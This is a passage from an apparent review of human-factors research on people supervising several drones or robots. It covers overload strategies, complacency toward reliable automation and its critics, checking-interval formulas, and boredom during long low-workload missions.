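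They also requested more postponements than the other groups. Some kept requesting the same postponement until the last possible moment, even though abandoning the target would have given the drone a better chance of reaching the next one on time. Successful requests often disrupted later deadlines. The software's advice had the same weakness, because it solved one drone's conflict without checking whether the change would cause another conflict.

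People with the plain table never used postponements to spread out their work. They asked for one only when they were about to miss a deadline, and their scores were about average. Their method was cruder, but they had time to carry it out. The forecast seems to have drawn people away from an easy method towards a more demanding one when they had the least time for it, the reverse of what Sperandio saw in controllers.

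Mitchell and colleagues suspect that this result is specific to their timeline design, which set no limit on how many busy periods it highlighted and did not show how uncertain each one was. The participants were also beginners, and an experienced operator might have learned to ignore the far end of the timeline.

### Attacks on withdrawn targets

During the missions, commanders sometimes withdrew a target after the drones had received their orders. The operator then got a red message in the chat window and heard an alert. Each operator nominally faced two withdrawals in the easier mission and three in the harder one, or 24 and 36 across the 12 participants. The drones destroyed one withdrawn target in the easier mission and seven in the harder one. The error rate rose from about 4 percent to 19 percent, so the extra withdrawals cannot explain the whole increase in errors.

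People with the table or the veto made more of these errors than the other two groups, but eight errors are too few to establish a difference. If there was one, it probably had different causes for the table and the veto. Mitchell and colleagues observed that the table users had developed a regular scan of the displays, much like the one pilots learn for their instruments. The scan helped them notice when a mission was going off plan, but it also became automatic. The researchers think that people concentrating on keeping it up were more likely to fire on a target they should have spared. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the order to hold fire usually came shortly before the drone was due to attack.

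The computer fired the weapons for the veto users, who seem to have left that job to it without checking the attacks against the latest orders, perhaps because they were attending to other tasks. They were not passive in general. Of the 13 attacks they correctly stopped, they used the veto button for only five and stopped the rest by removing the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. They seem to have regarded planning as their own job and firing as the computer's.

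Cummings and Mitchell also report that the veto group understood the current situation best but predicted events no better than the other groups. They say the scores came from questions asked in the chat window. According to the longer account, the scores are observers' ratings, which were used because the answers to the questions did not agree with the ratings. This weakens the finding, because the observers based their ratings partly on how long drones were left waiting, which is also a sign of poor performance.

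### Dropping some drones or serving them all

In the harder mission, some operators became so overloaded that they could no longer put the information together or decide what to do first. They then either supervised fewer drones and ignored the rest, or tried to keep serving all four and missed most of their deadlines.

Cummings and Mitchell illustrate each response with one operator. The operator who shed drones became confused about how to route one after a new target appeared. He tried several wrong routes, then gave up on that drone's targets and concentrated on two drones at a time. The abandoned drone circled for more than seven minutes, and he missed three targets, all on that drone's route. Another drone strayed slightly into a dangerous area, but two others followed their plans closely.

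The operator who tried to serve all four drones was the one who overlooked a circling drone for nearly five minutes. During that time he left a second drone waiting at a target, then sent it through a threat area, and he got a third to its target but did not fire in time. He missed six targets in all. He too eventually began sending drones home early and did much better with the rest, but by then he had already made most of his errors.

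The drone that the first operator shed circled for longer than the one the other operator forgot, so the total amount of neglect does not explain the difference. The difference seems to have arisen because the first operator confined the trouble largely to one aircraft. Across the whole experiment, lower scores were most strongly associated with more time that drones spent waiting because nobody had noticed them (a correlation of −0.89). The correlation was weaker, at −0.59, for time spent in a queue while the operator dealt with another drone.

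Still, the difference between three missed targets and six comes from only two operators, who chose their own strategies and may have differed in skill or in the difficulties they met. The second operator's improvement after he dropped a drone is better evidence in one respect, because it compares him with himself, but the mission may also have become easier by then. A proper test would tell some operators to drop a drone at the first sign of overload and others to keep all four.

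An overloaded operator might have to drop more than one drone. If four equally demanding drones need 120 percent of the operator's time, dropping one reduces this to 90 percent, still above the 70 percent level beyond which performance tends to suffer. Dropping two reduces it to 60 percent and leaves some time to recover.

### The cost of changing strategy

Operators may keep using an inferior method because switching takes time. In *Human Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman (2006) found that people supervising simulated robots were slower when they had to switch strategy than when they could continue with the same one. The delay was smaller with a flexible delegation interface, which lets the operator give broad orders and leave the details to the software, or control the vehicles more closely when necessary.

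Switching methods is worthwhile only if the new method saves more time than the switch takes. If switching takes 20 seconds and the new method saves 4 seconds per vehicle, the operator saves time overall only after serving more than five vehicles. Keeping to a routine can therefore be reasonable, particularly if the situation will soon change again. But an overloaded operator may never have 20 seconds to spare, even when the new method would save several minutes. Operators therefore have good reason to change methods early, as Sperandio's controllers did.

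A delegation interface helps only if the operator can rely on the broad orders. When the commanders of the Fort Campbell swarm could not rely on them, they were already in difficulty and had to switch to the slower method of picking vehicles individually.

### Predicting the operator's next action

Another line of research treats the operator's behaviour as a sequence and tries to predict what comes next. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, cite work by Boussemart and Cummings (2011), who used Markov models to predict the actions of people supervising automated systems. In the simplest Markov model, the probability of the next action depends only on the current one:

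P(next action = j | current action = i) = pᵢⱼ

An analyst estimates each pᵢⱼ by counting how often action j followed action i in recorded sessions. Boussemart and Cummings used a more elaborate version, the hidden semi-Markov model. Its states, such as planning a route, are hidden and are inferred from the operator's visible actions. "Semi-Markov" means that the model also represents how long each state lasts, so it could give a warning when an operator stays in one state much longer than usual.

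If a model can predict what operators do, their behaviour has a pattern, but that pattern may not be a routine the operators have formed. Some of it comes from the task. In the four-drone simulation, a drone had to be armed before it could fire, so any model would learn to predict firing after arming, even for someone on their first mission. Events create patterns too. If a new threat always requires a new route, the model will predict rerouting whenever a threat appears.

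Heavy load can make this problem worse by leaving people fewer options. Coeterier (1971) gave approach controllers between four and seven arriving aircraft to put in order for landing. Their strategies became more alike as traffic increased, and were more alike at every level of traffic for a runway with little room to manoeuvre. Coeterier attributed this to the controllers having few solutions to choose from in crowded or confined airspace. Observers could easily mistake the resulting similarity for a retreat into habit.

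A better test would measure how varied an operator's choices are when the options stay the same. One measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the operator turns next to vehicle i. If the operator is equally likely to turn to any of four drones, the entropy is 2 bits. If the operator always checks the drones in the same order, the last drone checked determines the next, so the entropy conditional on the last drone is zero. A fall in this conditional entropy as load rises would be evidence that the operator is forming a routine, provided the number of drones that could usefully be served next stays constant. The evidence would be stronger if the operator kept to the same order when another drone plainly needed help first.

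Few studies have checked whether people who supervise many robots form routines under load, so there is little direct evidence that they do. The claim rests mainly on studies of air traffic controllers and a few observations from the four-drone experiment. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski reviewed 35 non-military experiments in which one person supervised several robots. They list measures of workload, situation awareness, attention, trust and emotional state, along with results such as the number of victims found, but no measure of whether people's methods became more uniform. Twenty-two of the experiments measured workload, mostly with the NASA-TLX, which doesn't measure how people did the work.

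### When simplifying helps and when it fails

Skilled habits are useful because they leave attention free for other things. Eight of D'Arcy's controllers mentioned automatic actions when describing how their work had changed with experience. A habit causes an error when a situation resembles the usual one but needs a different response, as when a drone arrives on time at a target that commanders have withdrawn. But the four-drone participants had only about two hours of training, so their errors are weak evidence about the habits of someone who has done the job for years. Longer practice might make such errors rarer, because experts have more attention to spare, or more common, because their actions are more automatic.

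A fixed checking order protects against forgetting a vehicle entirely. An operator who looks at each of four drones for 15 seconds in turn returns to each after 45 seconds, so a stopped drone could not go unseen for five minutes. However, healthy drones get as much attention as those in trouble. A strict order makes most sense when vehicles fail silently and are about equally urgent, and less when one is known to need help. But people with many robots do not reliably pick the one that most needs them when they can choose freely. Many of D'Arcy's controllers tried to keep to the same scan but interrupted it to concentrate on a busy area, and some warned of tunnel vision. The errors of the table users also suggest that operators can look at a vehicle without understanding what they see.

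Load shedding works best when the vehicles are independent and the operator can leave one somewhere safe. A drone with plenty of fuel can be left circling, but if another drone relies on its camera, leaving it may create more work than it saves. Operators also need to choose what to drop before they lose track of it. In the four-drone experiment, the first operator gave up a drone only after he had become confused about its route. Handing a vehicle to a colleague avoids abandoning it but takes time when the operator has little to spare. Sixteen of D'Arcy's controllers said that people have to learn to ask for help before it is too late, for example before they are too busy to brief the helper.

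Accepting the first workable plan is sensible when waiting would do more harm than a better plan could do good, and when the operator can correct a poor choice later. It is riskier when one decision affects many others. The people with the forecast aid often postponed a deadline to solve an immediate problem and found out later how this affected the rest of the schedule. Having a backup plan reduces this risk. Sixty-five of D'Arcy's controllers said they always tried to work one out before giving the first instruction, though some of those interviewed did so only when they were not too busy.

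## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

Even operators who are not overloaded can neglect a machine because it has usually worked. Pilots and accident investigators called this complacency long before anyone produced it in a laboratory. The 1976 coding manual of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System described it as a kind of self-satisfaction (quoted in Prinzel, 2002, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*). The psychologist Earl Wiener noticed how often the word came up in accident analyses. In 1981 he defined complacency as a psychological state with "a low index of suspicion" and urged researchers to study it.

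An early experiment by Thackray and Touchstone (1989) did not find complacency. People did a simulated air traffic control task for two hours, with or without an aid that helped resolve conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. If people had come to rely on the aid, they should have handled the late failure badly, but they were slow to respond to the first failure and quicker to respond to the second.

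Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh suspected that Thackray and Touchstone's experiment had the wrong conditions for producing complacency. Its participants had only one task and did it for a fairly short time, whereas the pilots who reported complacency usually had several tasks at once.

### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a desktop flight simulation. In the first experiment, each person manually kept a drifting marker on target and managed the fuel. The computer watched the engine readings and dealt with malfunctions, but it missed some, and the person had to catch those. Each person worked for four half-hour sessions.

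The researchers varied the computer's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. Prinzel gives the two levels as 87.5 percent (14 of every 16 malfunctions) and 56.25 percent (9 of every 16). Reliability stayed high throughout for some participants and low for others. For a third group, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

People caught 82 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 percent when its reliability was constant. This gap appeared after only about 20 minutes.

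The level of reliability made little difference as long as it was constant. The computer missed seven of 16 malfunctions in the low-reliability group and only two in the high-reliability group. Surprisingly, the low-reliability group did equally poorly at catching the ones it missed, despite having more reminders that the computer could fail. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the consistency of the automation mattered more than its quality.

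The operator and computer together may handle slightly more malfunctions when the computer's reliability varies than when it is constantly high, even though the computer alone handles fewer. This rough estimate assumes that the operator's catch rates, 82 percent with varying reliability and 33 percent with constant reliability, hold at both high and low reliability. With constant high reliability, the computer handles 14 of 16 malfunctions and the operator catches a third of the other two, for a total of about 92 percent. With varying reliability, the computer handles an average of only 11.5 of 16, but the operator catches most of the rest, for a total of about 95 percent. With constant low reliability, the total is 71 percent.

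One proposed explanation is premature cognitive commitment, a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People accept a first impression without thinking about it because it doesn't seem to matter, and they keep it when they meet the same thing again in the same way. Automation with constant reliability would confirm the impression every few minutes, while varying reliability would disturb it. However, Prinzel also reports that it made no reliable difference whether people started with high or low reliability. The first impression alone therefore seems to explain less than what people kept seeing afterwards.

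### Attention moved to other work

In the second experiment, participants had no manual jobs and only watched the engine readings. They caught nearly all the failures, and the pattern of reliability no longer mattered.

The people with nothing else to do were the best monitors, and this result is the main reason for thinking that complacency is about where attention goes. If good automation just made people idle or careless, they should have been the worst. People also had good reason to attend to the manual jobs. A drifting marker gets worse within seconds when its operator looks away, but an engine reading is nearly always normal, so the operator usually learns nothing new by checking it.

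Sessions in the second experiment lasted half an hour, so it does not show that people can watch a dull display indefinitely. Attention fades on long, uneventful watches even when nothing else competes for it.

Even at its high reliability setting, the 1993 automation also missed one malfunction in eight, far more than a company would accept in a vehicle. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore studied automation that failed only once in a session, which is closer to what most operators face. People often missed the single failure when they had other tasks, and were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. Rare failures matter most in practice, but they are harder to study because each participant provides only one catch or miss instead of a percentage.

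Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found complacency in both novices and experts, including pilots and air traffic controllers. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome it, although training that exposes people to failures may help. Practice with automation that works may even teach people that checking is a waste of time.

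Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded where experienced air traffic controllers looked while they worked with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. At one point the aid missed a conflict. Controllers were more likely to notice such a conflict when they worked without the aid. Those who missed the conflict that the aid missed had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it. This is more direct evidence of reduced checking than a missed failure alone, because it measures the checking itself. But it is a correlation, and controllers who were struggling for some other reason might also have looked at the radar less.

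Putting the automated display where people were already looking did not fix poor monitoring in two 1997 studies. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the engine display to the centre of the screen. People still monitored it poorly when the automation's reliability was constant, and better when it varied. Duley and colleagues (1997) laid the automated task directly over the manual one, and people still missed failures even though both tasks were in view.

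These results suggest that people can stop checking in two ways. The controllers who missed the conflict seem to have looked elsewhere, while Duley's participants looked in the right place but apparently did not take in what was there. An eye-tracker would detect the first lapse but could easily record the second as a proper check. Someone supervising vehicles may therefore not be monitoring a camera feed even when it is in the middle of the screen.

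### How neglect builds up

Parasuraman and Manzey use attention to explain both complacency and automation bias. In their account, both result from a combination of the person's characteristics, the automation's behavior and the other demands of the situation. A person with other work to do gives the automated task less attention. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person gets no sign of having checked too little, and the next check seems even less worthwhile. The person gradually knows less about the state of the system but still performs well, because the machine is doing the job.

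A failure that the person notices can interrupt this process. Prinzel describes earlier research by Bonnie Muir and others in which trust fell after a malfunction, then recovered if no more followed. That may be why varying reliability helped in 1993, since every ten or twenty minutes people went through another period of low reliability that brought their attention back. Operators of very reliable machines see almost no failures that could remind them to check.

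Ordinary learning could be enough to make operators complacent, even if they don't feel self-satisfied. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer simulation built from a network of simple connected units, which learns by adjusting the links between them. The network cannot feel self-satisfied, but it reproduced the basic complacency effect, the benefit of varying reliability, the influence of task complexity and the effect of handing control back to the operator from time to time. This does not prove that people learn in the same way, since a model can produce the right pattern for the wrong reasons.

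### Trust and differences between people

Trust in a machine is only weakly linked to complacency, so it is probably not the main cause, and designers cannot rely on operators' trust ratings to detect it. Slides from a 2021 presentation published by the US National Academies distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from dependence, which is behaviour. The two tend to rise together, but the correlation is often low, and the presenter warns against using trust ratings as a substitute for measuring behaviour.

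People stop checking automation partly because they compare the machine with themselves. Lee and Moray found in the 1990s that operators tended to use automation when they trusted it more than their own ability to do the task by hand. Depending on their confidence in themselves, operators might leave everything to a machine they trust only modestly or prefer manual control over one they trust highly. Victor Riley added workload and skill as influences. A busy person may stop checking a machine they do not much trust because something else is more urgent.

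People also differ widely in how they use the same automation, and researchers have had limited success in predicting who will neglect it. Singh and colleagues found only a modest relation between monitoring failures and scores on their questionnaire about "complacency potential", a general tendency to rely on automation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a later ten-question questionnaire that updates the idea. When 475 people completed it online, their answers formed two groups, one of which concerned using automation to relieve workload. The questions therefore seem to measure more than one attitude, which might help explain why a single score predicts so little. However, online answers cannot show how operators will behave during a shift.

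Prinzel studied self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their ability to do a particular task, in this case monitoring. Greater confidence seemed to make complacency less likely, but it also limited how people used automation to manage their workload and increased other undesirable states of attention, a category that includes boredom and tunnel vision. A company that hired only people who like to monitor closely might miss fewer failures but overload its staff.

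### Missing advice and wrong advice

Automation can fail by leaving something out or by giving a wrong answer, and people respond to the two differently. Wickens and colleagues compared them in a simulated process-control task where participants diagnosed faults. Some had an aid that gave correct advice for several trials and then, without warning, gave either no advice or wrong advice. A control group never had an aid.

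Both kinds of failure were unexpected and came after the same experience of perfect automation. Earlier comparisons had not made the two equally unexpected. People who have seen an aid fall silent but have never seen it make a mistake will be better prepared for silence, so the comparison will partly measure their expectations.

While the aid was right, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately, with less workload. Speed, accuracy and workload all got worse when the advice disappeared or was wrong. Accuracy fell somewhat when the advice disappeared and much further when it was wrong. Wickens and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to complacency and the larger one to automation bias.

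Earlier research on alarms similarly found that false alarms tended to do more harm than missed events. The result also suggests that people in this task could still do the job themselves, since they went back to the evidence and managed, though slowly, when they had no advice. They had less reason to look at the evidence when wrong advice had already given them an answer.

Missing advice can still do harm. Participants in the 1993 experiment missed two-thirds of the constant automation's failures, which were failures to act. The difference is probably that someone already diagnosing a fault can see that the expected advice has not come, while someone busy with a joystick has to notice that there is a fault at all. For a drone supervisor, a blank space where a recommendation should be may be fairly safe, but an alert that fails to sound could go unnoticed for a long time.

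### How often should anyone check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that these experiments had not established complacency. Checking takes time that an operator could spend on something else. If a machine rarely fails, the best plan may be to check it rarely, and an operator who does so will sometimes miss a failure or notice it late. A researcher can't conclude from a missed failure that the operator checked too little without knowing how often they should have checked.

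A simple formula makes the point. It is only an illustration, and neither Moray and Inagaki nor the experimenters used it to judge the participants. Suppose that:

- each look at the machine costs c, because the operator neglects other work meanwhile
- faults that the machine does not deal with arise at an average rate of r per minute
- each minute that a fault goes undetected costs L

An operator who looks every T minutes pays c/T per minute for looking. A fault is equally likely to arise at any moment between two looks, so on average it goes undetected for T/2 minutes. The total is therefore:

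cost per minute = c / T + r × L × T / 2

Looking less often reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2c / (rL))

If c = 1, L = 2 and a fault arises every 100 minutes on average (r = 1/100), the best interval between checks is 10 minutes. If the machine becomes ten times more reliable (r = 1/1,000), the best interval is about 32 minutes. Faults then go undetected for an average of about 16 minutes instead of 5. Someone who saw only that longer delay might well call the operator complacent, even though the operator is checking at the best interval.

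Some faults are also temporary. An operator who has good reason to check only every ten minutes will catch just 40 percent of faults that stay visible for four minutes, so a low catch rate can result from a sensible plan.

The formula also gives another explanation of the 1993 results. When people had no manual work, checking the automation took almost nothing away from other tasks, so they had good reason to check constantly. When they had two other jobs, each check took more away from them. If a check takes four times as much away from other work, the best interval between checks doubles. We would therefore expect a contrast between the two experiments even if people divided their attention sensibly, so the contrast does not by itself show that they checked the automation too rarely.

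This explanation fits the two constant-reliability groups less well. The low-reliability group faced three and a half times as many uncorrected malfunctions as the high-reliability group. According to the formula, they should have checked nearly twice as often, but the share of failures they caught does not show that they did. The simplest reading is that people did not adjust their checking to the number of failures as much as they should have.

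But a different model can remove this objection. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In their model, the best plan did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier experimental data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have, which supports the original finding. Yet these people's monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should make it worse as people come to rely on the machine. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance.

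So two reasonable models differ even on whether reliability should affect checking. A standard is still useful, but researchers have to state and defend one before they can call anyone complacent. They also have to decide whose interests to include. An operator whose supervisor mainly notices unfinished paperwork may check a vehicle at intervals that are best for the operator but could be much too long for the passenger.

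Moray and Inagaki's argument also has a gap, because a formula for how often to look assumes that looking is enough to detect a failure. Duley's participants apparently had the display in view throughout, so they could have met any standard for how often to look and still missed the failures. The argument is strongest against researchers who infer from missed failures that people checked too little, and it applies less to people who check but don't take anything in.

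### Is complacency a "folk model"?

Some critics want to drop the word "complacency" altogether. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday account that sounds scientific but explains little. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that nobody can prove them wrong, and that people easily extend them to situations they were never meant to cover.

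The first charge fits Wiener's "low index of suspicion" and the coding manual's "self-satisfaction" quite well, because neither definition specifies what to measure. It fits the later experiments less well, because Parasuraman and his collaborators broke the idea into parts. An experimenter can change the pattern of reliability and the number of competing tasks, then measure where people look and whether they catch the failure, without making any claim about the operator's state of mind.

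Experiments can contradict the claim that steady automation and competing tasks together reduce detection of failures. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that people would handle a late automation failure badly, but the participants did not. Parasuraman and colleagues then argued that complacency needs several tasks at once. A critic could fairly say that they changed the claim to fit the result. However, the revised claim led to a new prediction, that the effect should disappear when monitoring is the only task, and the second 1993 experiment could have contradicted it. It is much harder to see what evidence could contradict the claim that a particular pilot crashed because of complacency.

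The third charge has most force in accident investigation. Prinzel discusses a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed on take-off from Detroit in August 1987, killing 154 of the 155 people on board. The flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed, were not extended. The crew had not used the checklist that would have revealed this, and the system that should have warned them was not working. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to complacent reliance on automation. That may be right, but an interruption or a rush to depart could also make a crew skip a checklist. Investigators have only the one crash to work from, so they can't take the other tasks away, as an experimenter can, and see whether people then catch the failure.

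Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in 2008. They argued that many experiments support the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, and that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, with help from computational models. They also argued that evidence can contradict claims about these concepts, and that the concepts are distinct from performance. Workload, for example, can be high while performance stays good.

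This is a good answer to the claim that such concepts are unscientific in general. It is a weaker defence of complacency, which was Dekker and Hollnagel's main example but is not one of the three concepts defended in the reply. Trust cannot substitute for complacency, because trust and behaviour are only loosely related. Even if researchers can measure a concept, investigators may still use it without measuring anything.

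In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Sidney Dekker objected to Parasuraman and Manzey's model linking complacency, attention and loss of situation awareness. Drawing on the psychologist John Flach, he argued that the reasoning is circular because people explain a loss of awareness by complacency, then cite the loss of awareness as evidence of complacency. He accused American investigators of reasoning this way in their report on a 2006 crash at Lexington, Kentucky, in which a crew took off from the wrong runway and 49 people died.

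Researchers can avoid the circular reasoning by recording too few looks at a display before a failure, which is evidence of poor checking that does not depend on the outcome. Metzger and Parasuraman's eye-tracking comes close, but there is still no agreed standard for how many looks would have been enough. Dekker says that Moray and Inagaki showed complacency to be nonsense, but their argument does not require that conclusion. If the problem is a missing standard, supplying one would make the term usable.

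Dekker also worries about blame. He describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and had therefore been negligent in an accident that killed two people. In hindsight, one can always find something the operator should have noticed. Moray and Inagaki had a similar concern. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the word in safety investigations, quotes them as saying that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". The experiments give little support for using the word to blame operators. They produced large differences in detection by changing the automation and the other tasks, which a designer or an employer usually chooses.

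Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) proposed studying the characteristics of performance and paying less attention to uncertain states of mind. Much of the better evidence on complacency is already of this kind, since it consists of catches, misses and eye movements. But Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, make a broader complaint that their field treats people as components of a work system, like the parts of a machine. That complaint applies to the formula for the best checking interval as much as to the theory of complacency, because the formula treats the operator as a sensor that switches on every ten minutes and always detects what is in front of it.

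## Does complacency appear with many vehicles, and does having little to do make it worse?

Most of the experiments that established that complacency occurs tested one person in one simulated cockpit. Supervising a fleet could make complacency more likely, because the operator has more automated systems to neglect. It could also make complacency less likely, because moving between vehicles breaks up the monotony and may keep the operator alert.

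### Two hours with four drones

Researchers at the University of Central Florida, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere tested this in an experiment published in 2019. After about an hour of training, each of 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The drones followed their routes automatically and sent back images, which the students had to handle within a time limit. In the easier task, students counted green diamonds on a map. In the harder one, they checked whether the software had correctly distinguished enemy tanks from nearly identical friendly ones.

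The software recommended an answer for every image, and the student either confirmed it or chose another, so this was management by consent. The advice was right 86.7 percent of the time for 67 students and 60 percent of the time for the other 64. Students had to respond about twice a minute, counting both the images and smaller jobs such as answering questions in a chat window. The researchers chose this slow pace to make the students tired and bored.

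Students with the more reliable software were more accurate at both tasks. Accuracy on the easier task wavered in the first hour but was mostly steady in the second. On the tank task, students with the less reliable software were fairly steady for 45 minutes, got worse over the next hour, and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. Students with the more reliable software had a smaller and shorter dip. In standard laboratory tests of vigilance (sustained attention), most of the decline comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes. The varied work may have delayed the decline in this study.

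The researchers expected tired students to save effort by relying more on the software. They measured reliance as the share of recommendations that students confirmed. This share showed no clear trend on the easier task, but it fell over the session on the tank task, especially with the less reliable software. Students tended to confirm more recommendations than the software's accuracy justified at the start, and fewer at the end. Careful checking cannot explain the low share at the end, because 86.7 percent of the better software's recommendations were correct, and anyone who confirmed fewer must have rejected some correct ones.

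The researchers suggest that judging the software's advice was itself a task, and that tired students dropped it by ignoring the advice, which is nearly the opposite of complacently accepting it. The students also let more images time out after the first 45 minutes, whichever software they had.

However, the experiment was not a close test of the complacency found in 1993. The software's reliability was roughly constant for everyone, so the experiment had no varying automation to compare with steady automation. The software also asked for a decision on every image, whereas the 1993 automation failed silently. Overall accuracy can also hide complacency, because a student who approved every recommendation from the better software on the tank task would still have been right 86.7 percent of the time.

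Personality did not predict performance, although more neurotic and less conscientious students reported more distress. Students who were more distressed at the end of the session had let more images of both kinds time out. They were also less accurate on the tank task with the less reliable software, but tended to be more accurate with the more reliable software. Students who felt more engaged missed fewer images in the easier task. Students' feelings did not predict how much they depended on the software. Because they rated their feelings after the session, distress may have been partly a result of doing badly.

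### Four quiet hours

Real surveillance can be much quieter than two decisions a minute. As MIT News reports, a drone mission may involve watching one suspected hideout for days, weeks or months. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, cites a study in which 92 percent of Predator drone pilots reported moderate to total boredom. (This is Christin Hart, not the co-creator of the NASA-TLX.)

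Hart's own experiment at MIT lasted four hours. Participants sat in groups of three in a mock control room, each supervising a separate team of four simulated vehicles that searched for, tracked and destroyed targets. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target became available each hour. The software prompted participants to review its plans every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The rest of the time, they could read, use their phones, browse the internet or talk. Software failures spoiled the data from 9 of the 39 participants.

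The required work took up 1.87 percent of the session, about four and a half minutes, but people spent 11.4 percent, about 27 minutes, working with the controls. How often the software prompted them had little effect on that time. They created the extra work themselves, mainly by ordering more searches and revising plans. Busier people found and destroyed targets sooner, but their vehicles tracked targets slightly less well, apparently because these people kept interrupting software that tracked better on its own.

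Video recordings showed that people were focused on the task 34 percent of the time, divided their attention 22 percent of the time and were distracted 44 percent of the time. Focused attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. People who focused more tended to score better, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and fell just short of statistical significance.

The two best performers stayed engaged in different ways. The winner, a 19-year-old student, worked in a silent room and was focused 75 percent of the time. The runner-up argued about politics with another participant for about two hours, but turned back to his vehicles about once every 86 seconds. The woman he was arguing with looked away from him at the same moments, but usually at a project on her laptop, and she was not among the top performers. Two others in the top eight were distracted about 70 percent of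 the time.

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues later published the experiment as a journal article, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). They report that the runner-up scored only 1 percent below the winner and that four of the top five were distracted more than a third of the time. They conclude that people can manage the distraction of a boring job by switching attention efficiently. They also write in the abstract that reaction times "generally decreased" over the four hours. Literally, this means that people responded faster as their attention fell, perhaps because of practice, but the phrase may instead mean that their responses got worse.

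Low workload did not always harm performance. Hart compared these results, from a quiet four-hour mission, with an earlier ten-minute mission on the same simulator that kept people busy 30 to 70 percent of the time. Over a third of the people in the quiet mission destroyed every hostile target, but five destroyed none. In the busy mission, everyone destroyed at least one, but nobody destroyed them all. The comparison is not quite fair, because the quiet mission had only two hostile targets and the busy one had five.

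Hart's experiment could not properly test how workload affects performance. Hart had meant to compare three levels of workload, but the participants made themselves about equally busy at all three. Hart still concludes that performance does not fall at low workload in the way predicted by the Yerkes–Dodson curve, an upside-down U which implies that people do badly with too little work as well as with too much.

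A follow-up experiment suggests that distraction depends heavily on the person supervising. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, gave nine MIT students two similar four-hour sessions, one with chimes that prompted them to look back at the screen. These students were distracted only 12 percent of the time. The chimes did not reliably improve scores and confused some people who were already paying attention. The most distracted student scored above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them, which is only weak evidence that chimes help some people. A questionnaire on proneness to boredom did not predict performance, and the best and worst performers had the same score on it.

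Experience with video games may help in a busy job and hurt in a quiet one. Regular gamers in Hart's experiment were worse at destroying targets, which Hart attributes to their being used to constant stimulation. *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017) used the Florida drone simulation with low and high task demands and found that gaming experience was associated with less distress and better performance. The two simulations also differed in other ways, so workload is only a plausible explanation for the different results.

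### How an average hides the dangerous moment

Long quiet periods and overload can occur in the same shift. Suppose routine work keeps an operator busy for 12 minutes of a four-hour shift, or 5 percent of the time. Then three vehicles each need two minutes of help within the same three minutes. The operator now has six minutes of work to do in three, a workload of 200 percent, but the average for the shift rises only to 7.5 percent. A manager who looked only at the average might well give this operator more vehicles.

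A quiet period can also make the next busy one harder, because an operator who has been reading needs longer to catch up with the vehicles than one who has been following them. Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) similarly warn that boredom during long periods of low workload can do harm when the operator later has to act.

Targets in Hart's mission stayed available for a long time, so the runner-up's habit of checking every 86 seconds worked well. If a hazard lasted only 20 seconds and no alarm sounded, evenly spaced checks at that rate would catch it only about 23 percent of the time.

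Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested more directly how people handle sudden demand after a quiet period. Their 32 participants, some of them gamers and some ships' navigators, watched one or three simulated ships for 5 or 30 minutes, then had 20 or 60 seconds to intervene when a problem arose. Each participant did this twice. The automation detected the first problem and handed over control, but participants had to notice the second themselves.

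The length of the quiet period affected boredom but made only a minor difference to performance. People did worse when they supervised three ships, had less time to act or lacked a decision aid. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that boredom ruins the response to an emergency, though half an hour may be too short to show the effect. In the Florida experiment, accuracy on the tank task began its long decline only after 45 minutes, and Hart reports that military drone pilots' shifts average 8 hours in the US Army and 12 in the Air Force.

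### Remote supervisors of cars

Experiments with driverless cars suggest that people supervising few vehicles may intervene too much. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), by Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell, describes an experiment in which 24 people monitored three, five, seven or nine simulated cars. Their only task was to identify cars that needed help and hand them to another remote operator. This separated watching from helping, which many earlier estimates of fan-out had combined.

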